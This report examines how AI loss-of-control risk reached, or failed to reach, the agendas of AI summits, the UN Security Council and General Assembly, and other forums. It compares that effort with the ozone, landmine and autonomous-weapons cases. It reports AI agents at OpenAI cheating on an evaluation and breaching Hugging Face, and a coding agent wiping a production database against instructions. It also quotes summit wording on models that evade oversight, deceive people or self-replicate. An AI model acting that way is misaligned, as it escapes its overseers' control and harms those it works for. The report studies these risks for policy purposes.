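# Getting AI loss-of-control risk onto the agendas of summits, the United Nations and other meetings of governments

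## What does "loss of control" mean, and what does it take to put it on a diplomatic agenda?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", in the words of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, some governments and some AI companies have tried to get governments to discuss this risk with one another at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, at the United Nations, in the G20 group of large economies, and in talks between the United States and China.

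The main argument for taking loss of control to diplomats is that a failure need not stay in the country where it starts. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that events in one or a few countries could set off the worst outcomes for every country, so each state has a selfish interest in how the others behave. The Panel added a more practical reason in its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

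### Frontier AI, misalignment and the three conditions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described these as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition is relative to "today's" models, diplomats who use it never have to revise their text when better models arrive, but it gives inspectors nothing to measure.

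Misalignment means that an AI system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. The word "consistently" distinguishes it from ordinary error. According to the Panel, as quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and developers can often fix that by making it more competent. Making a misaligned system more competent can worsen the problem, because the system also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel's example was an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps) being tested at OpenAI tried to cheat on an evaluation and, in the process, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

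Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, says people can lose control of an AI system when three conditions occur together: it has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings allow it to do so. The surroundings are the easiest for governments to address, because security inspectors already know how to check network isolation, passwords and permissions. Goals and capabilities are much harder, because researchers have not agreed which of them, past which thresholds, could cause loss of control. For that reason, Stix and colleagues base their policy advice on a system's surroundings: where people use it, what it can act on, and what it has permission to do. They also argue that solving alignment would not end the risk, because a malfunction in a system with enough access could cause loss of control without any misaligned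 goal.

### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe it must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers cases where people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, reserves the term for systems "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU definition covers this case, but the Safety Report's does not, because people regained control easily. The UN Panel's definition is closer to the EU's because it does not require that control be impossible to regain. Ministers may therefore disagree about whether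 loss of control has already happened or is a remote speculation simply because they have read different documents.

Stix and colleagues' answer was to sort outcomes by degree. They went through 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Of these they kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price, half of them from existing cost estimates and half from their own rough calculations. They ended with three degrees:

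- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, with a cost below about $1.4 billion.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They then scored each scenario from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts $550 trillion at the top of the scale. The threshold scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71, so none of them is a Deviation.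 Eight were Bounded, including engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. The other four, which all ended in extinction, were Strict.

The scores are less reliable than they look. Stix and colleagues meant to measure both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but they used the same dollar figure for both, so the plot's two axes show the same measurement. Extinction is also unusually easy to price, as they acknowledge, which may inflate its share of the 12. The lower boundary of $1.4 billion is based on the United States, and a far smaller loss would be a national emergency in many smaller states.

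Still, the categories help classify real events. People stopped the Hugging Face breach, so it belongs under Deviation unless its costs prove very large. The breach matters anyway, because Stix and colleagues allow that contained cases can be early signs of worse ones. They also warn that loss of control may happen gradually, with no identifiable moment when it occurred. This is awkward for diplomats, who mostly meet about events.

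### Misuse and military AI

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person with bad intentions uses a working system, for example to prepare a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The British hosts chose these two risks for their 2023 summit and kept them separate on the programme. Governments have decades of practice in dealing with hostile people through export controls, policing and non-proliferation treaties. Loss of control involves no hostile person, and the danger comes from a company's own product. Its home government is usually proud of that product, which makes the subject more delicate to raise with that government.

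The Panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, and governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. States discuss lethal autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Since 2023, some have also met at summits on responsible military AI. The shared vocabulary causes confusion. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, participants endorsed a declaration on "maintaining human control" in AI-enabled weapon systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. In that debate, human control means that a person keeps the decision to use force. A drone could lack human control in this sense even if it followed its programme perfectly. Loss of control, by contrast, could involve a civilian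 coding agent and no weapon.

In practice, governments discuss loss of control alongside other AI risks. France prepared a Security Council meeting for 23 September 2026, the first specifically about possible loss of control of advanced models, but also put autonomous weapons and misuse by non-state groups on the programme (ABC Color, *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA*, 2026).

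### Who decides what governments discuss

Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for the process by which some issues get officials' attention and others don't. In diplomacy, this depends largely on procedure, which differs between forums.

The key figure in the UN Security Council is the president, an office that passes to a different one of the 15 members each month. The president plans the month's programme with the other members, who adopt it at the start of the month, and usually picks a "signature event". South Korea chose cybersecurity for its event in June 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Programme of Work for June 2024* (2024). When it next held the presidency, in September 2025, it chose AI, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Bengio among the expected briefers. The Council's earlier formal meetings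 on AI came about the same way, under the British presidency in July 2023 and the American one in December 2024.

A president also frames the discussion through a concept note, a short paper that sets out the subject and the questions for speakers. The Council encourages presidents to write these early in its working methods, the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024). South Korea circulated its note in a letter dated 18 September, six days before the debate, and the president drew members' attention to it before anyone else spoke, according to the UN (2025) transcript. The French meeting of 2026 had four guiding questions, which covered the risks of rapid AI progress for world peace, the response of states and others, diplomatic and confidence-building measures, and ways to evaluate and verify models fast enough.

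Permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot veto the holding of a meeting, because under the UN Charter that is a procedural question decided by nine votes. France could therefore hold the 2025 debate even though President Trump had just told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist" scheme for the AI industry. Permanent members can veto a resolution, however, and even a presidential statement, which is weaker, needs every member's agreement. Holding one meeting also does not oblige the next Council president to hold another. The 2025 debate took place under the Council's general item on maintaining international peace and security, so AI did not get its own agenda item.

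Members of the UN Security Council who would rather keep AI off its agenda seldom have to deny the risk, because they can say that the subject belongs in another forum. Security Council Report recorded in 2025 that some members preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, and that Russia in particular worried that the Council would pre-empt the talks on autonomous weapons and on the security of information technology.

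The General Assembly is slower and more open. To propose a new item, a state sends a letter citing the relevant rule of procedure, with an explanatory memorandum and sometimes a draft resolution, according to the UN's guide to agenda documents. A steering body, the General Committee, recommends whether to include it, and the Assembly decides. Each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions rarely bind anyone, but it can create institutions, such as the Scientific Panel. Member states agreed on the panel in principle in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Assembly settled its terms in a resolution that, the UN notes, it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

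The host of an AI summit decides nearly everything about it. The UK chose the two risks for Bletchley, limited attendance to about 100 people, and said that misinformation, bias and job losses from automation were better left to existing international processes. The next host could choose differently without holding a vote or giving reasons. The G20 is similar in that the country holding the annual presidency proposes the priorities, but the other members' representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the leaders' declaration line by line.

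Weapons talks under the conventional weapons treaty run on consensus, so a single delegation can hold up the mandate, the programme or the final report. For a meeting between two leaders, a handful of staff on each side settle the topics beforehand, and either side can remove a topic without publicly explaining why.

| Forum | Members | Who controls the agenda | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
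| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | The member holding the monthly presidency, in consultation with the others | Binding resolutions, presidential statements, or just a public record |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Any state can request an item; the Assembly decides on its General Committee's advice | Mostly non-binding resolutions; new UN bodies and negotiations |
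| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites | The host government | Voluntary declarations and company pledges |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | The country holding the annual presidency | A leaders' declaration by consensus; working groups |
| Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | States that have joined the treaty | All of them, by consensus | Reports and, if everyone agrees, a binding protocol |
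| Bilateral meetings | Two governments | The leaders' staff on both sides | Joint statements, expert dialogues, treaties |

### Five stages, and one phrase from Bletchley

"On the agenda" can mean anything from a line in a speech to an inspection regime. An issue's agenda stage is how far it has got:

1. Leaders or officials raise it in speeches.
2. Governments name it in an agreed text.
3. It gets a meeting of its own.
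4. It gets a standing body.
5. Governments accept obligations that others can check.

An issue need not go through these steps in order. For example, a Security Council president can call a meeting on its own initiative, without any agreed text before or after.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in November 2023, attributes substantial risks to intentional misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union, which is stage 2. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the declaration. The quoted wording is loose enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and human extinction, which probably helped to get so many signatures.

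The UK could be blunter where it spoke only for itself as chair. Its chair's statement listed loss of control by name among the harms that participants found particularly pressing. The subject also had its own roundtable, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo. The summary of that roundtable in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which nobody had to sign, mentions a possible pause in some frontier development. The roundtable was one of eight sessions that day, so it was a step towards stage 3 but did not quite reach it.

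The declaration's signatories also resolved to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, but they set up no body to deal with control. They came closest to stage 5 in a passage on transparency, which encourages developers and others to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control" but sets no deadline and appoints no one to check. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament's upper house, has since described the UK as having adopted "non-statutory principles regarding loss of control" by signing such declarations. That is a generous description of ten words in a communiqué, but it shows officials later citing the phrase as a commitment.

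## How did earlier dangers reach diplomatic agendas?

Political scientists have built theories of agenda-setting by studying which technical dangers governments took up before AI. Five of those theories make predictions clear enough to test. Ozone depletion, landmines and autonomous weapons are reasonable test cases because the first two led to binding treaties, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons in one forum since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule.

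### Five theories and what they predict

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, spent the late 1970s interviewing officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to find out why some subjects became urgent there. He concluded that three streams run side by side. In the problem stream, officials learn from statistics, accidents and complaints that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections, new ministers and changes in public mood alter what leaders will risk. An issue gets onto the agenda when somebody joins the three, and Kingdon called the short period in which that is possible a policy window. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or when the event that opened it drops out of the news. His theory predicts that a shock achieves little unless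 a workable proposal already exists. But he built it for one national government, and it is little help in explaining a forum in which 128 governments must all agree.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, Peter Haas (1992) argued that ministers who do not understand a technical problem cannot work out where their country's interest lies, so they turn to experts who can explain it. He called a network of such experts an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Members who take posts in ministries and international secretariats can keep their influence after the first alarm has passed. If Haas is right, governments that employ these experts should act earlier, and negotiators should bargain over options that the experts drew up.

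Haas accepted that power limits the influence of experts. One of his contributors, G. John Ikenberry, found in a study of post-war economic planning that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases cannot show how often governments ignore experts who agree with one another.

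Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink traced how a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads among states. A few committed promoters first persuade some governments. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others join with little pressure from their own citizens, because they want legitimacy, conformity or esteem. Eventually almost nobody questions it. Women's suffrage spread this way. It took from 1848 to 1930 for 20 states to adopt it, and some 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point seldom comes before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and that it also matters whether these include the "critical" states, without which the norm would fail in its purpose. They admitted that they could not explain why tipping happens or predict when it will.

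Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how campaigners who cannot persuade their own government pass information to organisations abroad, which get other governments and international bodies to put pressure on it. *The Boomerang Pattern* (Bassano, 2014) called their account the first clear model of international human rights activism. Keck and Sikkink argued that campaigns win support most easily over bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when they can point to who is responsible. According to the reading notes on their book at adambrown.info, women's networks grew rapidly once they took up violence against women as a human rights issue, which drew more attention than suffrage, discrimination and equality ever had. It is less certain that outside pressure works, and *The path of the boomerang* notes recent findings that it can make human rights conditions worse.

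R. Charli Carpenter studied why some causes never gain international attention. She argues that a handful of well-connected organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), act as gatekeepers for the rest, including donors and UN officials. They consider how serious a harm is, but also whether the cause fits their mandate, whether a partner already covers it, and who is asking. For example, child-protection organisations long passed over children born of wartime rape. Her theory predicts that a cause backed only by outsiders will stay marginal, however good the evidence, until a gatekeeper adopts it.

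### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise intact into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them up and release chlorine atoms, each able to destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer, though nobody had yet measured a decline.

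The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the UN Environment Programme opened treaty talks in 1982. For three years the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries sought a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community sought a cap on production capacity. Each of these two main camps was proposing what it had already done at home. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed its members to little more than research and sharing information, although the delegates also agreed to keep negotiating on CFCs.

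Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. The "ozone hole" was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible incident that draws official attention to a problem specialists already know about. It fits Kingdon's theory well because proposals and a negotiating timetable already existed. Its effect on the final bargaining is less clear. Nobody had yet established the cause, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the negotiators had not relied on the hole as evidence. Two weeks after the signing, NASA announced the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine.

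In his own study of the case, Haas credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who framed the problem before the bargaining began and identified specific policies. As his theory predicts, the United States, where the network was strongest, pushed hardest for deep cuts. But deep cuts also served its material interests. American officials put the value of preventing skin cancers so far above the cost of replacing CFCs that the country would have gained even by cutting alone. CFCs made up only about 2% of sales at Du Pont, the largest producer. The company expected domestic rules anyway, wanted its European competitors to face the same ones, and thought it could sell substitutes within a few years. In September 1986 it publicly supported international limits.

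Some two dozen governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The subject had gone from a chemistry paper to stage 5, obligations that others can check, in 13 years. The protocol bound members to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, gave developing countries ten more years, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It could take effect only once at least 11 members, accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, so small users could not bring it into force alone. Members also had to review the cuts regularly against new science, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs.

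### Landmines, 1992 to 1997

Surgeons and aid workers knew what landmines did to people, but armies kept them because they were cheap and useful. Six aid and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, with Jody Williams as its coordinator. The obvious forum for a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before armies had put them into general use, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). In May 1996 they tightened the rules on mines but would not ban them.

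In October 1996, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban on anti-personnel landmines to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised his allies by asking them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Austria drafted a text. The final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but the other governments refused. More than 120 governments signed in Ottawa that December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

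Finnemore and Sikkink used the landmine ban as evidence for their tipping point. By their count, 60 states, about a third of the total, supported the ban by May 1997, and many more quickly followed. Kingdon's politics stream also played a part, since Britain and France, both mine producers, came to support the ban that spring and summer, just after elections brought in new governments. The boomerang worked only in part, because American campaigners, some of them Vietnam veterans, helped win over most of the world but not their own government. The United States did over time stop deploying mines and reduce its stockpiles, according to WGCU.

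The mine ban treaty could do a lot of good without the great powers because a mine mostly endangers the people who live near it. A government that clears its minefields protects its own citizens, whatever Russia or the United States does. But even a widely supported norm can weaken. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

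### Autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2026

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A small group of academics formed a committee to campaign against them in 2009, but for three years the big humanitarian organisations showed little interest. Human Rights Watch took up the cause in November 2012 and helped to launch the Stop Killer Robots coalition the following spring. By November 2013 the members of the conventional weapons treaty had agreed to hold talks. This sequence fits Carpenter's theory closely, because the evidence had hardly changed but a gatekeeper had adopted the cause. The talks began in 2014, and a standing group of governmental experts first met in 2017.

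The issue reached stage 4 in under five years and has stayed there. The experts adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019. By 2026 they had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. The need for consensus also affected the content. In September 2026, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

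The treaty's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year, and seven countries, none of them a great power (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama), proposed to start negotiating a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia delayed proceedings on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). Early on the last morning, the delegates announced a compromise that extended the talks by two years, to 2028. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters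 that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

Press accounts differ on who was responsible for the lack of consensus on negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, puts most of the blame on Russia and cites diplomats who thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel. WGCU counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them, with Britain, among those that preferred a non-binding deal.

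The number of supporters would not have predicted this outcome. In October 2026, 163 states, more than four fifths of the UN's membership, backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Halfway through the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 in favour of a binding one. Both figures are well above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third. But the conference did not decide by counting votes, and the states that held out are among those that matter most because they are developing the weapons.

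Campaigners know that states can also negotiate outside the convention. Antena 3 notes that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years (a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions is a partial exception) and that states went elsewhere to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted by РБК-Украина, said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which is about how long the landmine treaty took. Leaving the forum has greater drawbacks this time, though. Landmines were an old weapon that most armies could do without, whereas armies now see drones as central to modern war, and a treaty without the main producers would mostly bind countries that do not make these weapons. Such a treaty might still stigmatise the weapons, as the Ottawa treaty did with mines.

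### Five conditions for success

All three dangers got diplomats' attention, so attention alone cannot explain why only two led to treaties. Five conditions seem to matter for turning it into binding rules:

1. People can picture the harm and trace it to a cause. It need not have happened on any scale yet, as the ban on blinding lasers shows.
2. Experts broadly agree on the cause, and some of them work inside governments. They need not agree on everything. Adler (1992) found that the American arms-control experts behind the first limits on anti-missile defences were really several factions with common rivals.
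3. A simple proposal that others can check exists before the moment arrives, such as halving the use of five chemicals or banning one type of weapon.
4. Willing states can go ahead without the unwilling, either by voting or by moving to another forum.
5. The states and companies that cause the danger can afford to stop, or else the rules do good without them.

Governments can reach agreement even in a forum where any state can block it, if the deal requires them to give up little. The ban on blinding lasers was adopted by consensus, probably because no major power badly wanted the weapons. An agreement on autonomous weapons would require states to give up more, and any state can block that one too. Three cases are too few to establish the five conditions, and someone who began with dangers that diplomats never discussed might draw up a different list.

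### How loss of control compares

The harm from loss of control lies mostly in the future, as did the harm from CFCs when negotiations began. But the ozone negotiators had a quantity that any country with the right instrument could measure, and nobody has a comparable number for control over AI systems. Campaigners also have no counterpart to the landmine survivors who spoke at conferences in the 1990s, since the Hugging Face breach of 2026 harmed computer systems and injured nobody. By Keck and Sikkink's reasoning, that makes public support harder to win. After the Geneva conference, the ICRC warned in the statement quoted by ABC Color that AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. It gave this as a reason to regulate autonomous weapons, so in Carpenter's terms a gatekeeper has noticed loss of control without adopting it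 as an issue.

AI researchers also have a weaker claim to consensus than the ozone scientists had. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argued that the field has many ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, but no established process for reaching consensus on policy. He wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to establish one and to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tries to settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting and describes any remaining uncertainty in standard terms. The UN Scientific Panel, created after Bommasani wrote the paper, may fill part of the gap, and Adler's study suggests that it could help negotiators without settling every dispute.

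A simple proposal that others can check is harder to find for AI. Arms inspectors can usually measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside: the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No one can yet examine an AI model and produce comparably conclusive evidence of the harm it might do. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, that the product is digital, and that it may change while diplomats are still negotiating. Regular reviews like those under the Montreal Protocol offer a partial answer to the pace of change, but the protocol's list of five chemicals is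 harder to copy because what counts as frontier AI keeps changing.

Loss of control looks more like ozone depletion than autonomous weapons because so few companies build frontier models that an agreement among a handful of governments would cover most of the danger. Individuals and criminal groups, by contrast, can buy or make some autonomous weapons, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KIOS. The small number of developers also makes the Ottawa route much less useful. A hundred countries could make their own citizens safer by banning mines, but a treaty on loss of control without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers. A rule like Montreal's, under which the treaty takes effect only when the largest producers or users have joined, would fit the problem better, but it would give those countries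 a veto.

The economic stakes are also far higher than they were for CFCs. Du Pont could give up a product that brought in 2% of its sales, whereas frontier models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and both Washington and Beijing see AI as a source of national power. CFC makers could also expect to sell substitutes, but AI developers have no similar fallback. Agreement is easier than in talks on autonomous weapons in one respect, because armies want those weapons but no government wants an AI system that it cannot stop. Governments and companies do want the rapid progress that might produce such a system, however, and they would have to bargain over how much of it to give up.

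## Why did the AI summits take up loss of control in 2023 and give it less room by 2026?

Britain could put loss of control on the programme at Bletchley because a summit's host chooses the subject without a vote. Its interest was recent. In March 2023 the government's white paper on AI regulation mentioned existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, only briefly, as high in impact and low in probability. By early June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a world summit on AI safety.

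### From the pause letter to Bletchley

On 22 March 2023, a week before the white paper came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused training.

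On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no specific demands, which made it easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this statement, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

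Sunak met those three company heads in Downing Street on 24 May. According to their joint account with him, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and possible ways to cooperate internationally. The account does not mention a summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, who said Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from the economy to the risks. They said he asked why the three had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to the summit, and got each to promise his government early access to new models.

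The dates fit awkwardly because the extinction statement came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known of it in advance, since organisers collect signatures before they publish, or the two sources may have merged separate conversations.

Sunak's public remarks are firmer evidence. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". On 26 October, a week before the summit, he said in a speech at the Royal Society that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement in full, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet.

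Sunak used the warnings to justify the summit, but that they caused it is an inference, and the order of events counts partly against it. The government created its Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, in April, before the extinction statement and the Downing Street meeting. The G7 group of rich democracies had already agreed in May to work together on AI safety, and the joint account of 24 May described Britain as "well placed to lead" that discussion. Matthew Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, credited the prime minister with attempting global leadership in an area that matters to the country. In Kingdon's terms, the warnings supplied the problem, the taskforce supplied a proposal (that governments should test models themselves), and Sunak's wish for an international role supplied the politics.

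Advisers helped to connect them. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped to design the taskforce that spring and then led the summit negotiations, according to a profile in TIME. Bletchley Park announced that the government had appointed him and Jonathan Black to prepare the meeting. Black had been Britain's sherpa at the G7 and G20, so he knew how to get many governments to agree on a text. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called in the Financial Times that April for a slower race towards "God-like AI", became the taskforce's chair in June. Some journalists credited people linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the gravest dangers, with changing Sunak's mind. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly personal connections, and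 the public record does not show which adviser, letter or conversation persuaded him.

Clifford's negotiations produced two agreements at Bletchley. China signed the declaration, which the UK published on the first day. On the second day Sunak hosted a smaller group of countries "with shared values", without China, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. There he announced that leading companies would let governments test models before release. He was not seeking binding regulation. Gill noted that critics had complained beforehand of a "doom-laden" programme. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that, despite the carping, the meeting had moved the world forward on AI safety.

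### The four agreed texts compared

Each summit ended with a text that governments could sign, though none of the four is binding.

| Summit | On control | On severe risk | On testing | United States and China | Agenda stage for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Developers responsible for safety testing; governments to build tools and expertise | Both signed | 2, and close to 3 because of its own roundtable |
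| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that could "evade human oversight"; "misalignment" | "Severe risks", with thresholds to follow | Outside evaluations; common guidelines through safety institutes | Only the United States signed | 2, in more exact words |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | Nothing specific | A nod to companies' earlier promises | Only China signed | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | "Industry-led voluntary measures"; a shared library of tools and benchmarks | Both signed | 1 at most |

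The Bletchley signatories were vague about control but blunt about how severe the harm could be, and they said it could be "either deliberate or unintentional". The text published by the UK government gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The signatories took a smaller role themselves, agreeing to develop evaluation metrics, testing tools and scientific expertise, while each country could build its own policies.

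By the Seoul summit, ministers could describe what a loss of control might look like. They wrote about specific model behaviours and linked them to thresholds past which a risk would count as severe.

The Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not add to them. Its signatories promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity, but most of the text is about access, jobs, energy, and market concentration.

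The governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi covered safety in a short passage called "Secure and Trusted AI". The closest they came to the concerns raised at Bletchley was to note that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. They used the phrase "take note" six times, each time about a charter, platform, network or playbook, nearly all voluntary, whereas the governments at Bletchley had mostly "resolved" to do things.

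The only texts that both the United States and China signed are Bletchley's, which has a loose phrase about control, and New Delhi's, which doesn't mention it. China did not sign the more exact Seoul text, and neither did Brazil or Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley. The Seoul text does not explain China's absence, and four texts are too few to prove that exact language drives countries away. But advocates who want both powers to sign have so far had to accept wording that commits neither to much.

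### What ministers and companies promised in Seoul

The fourth paragraph of the safety section in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most detailed thing that governments agreed on this subject at any of the summits. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They gave three examples of how it might do so:

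- It gets round its safeguards.
- It manipulates or deceives people.
- It copies and adapts itself without a person's explicit approval.

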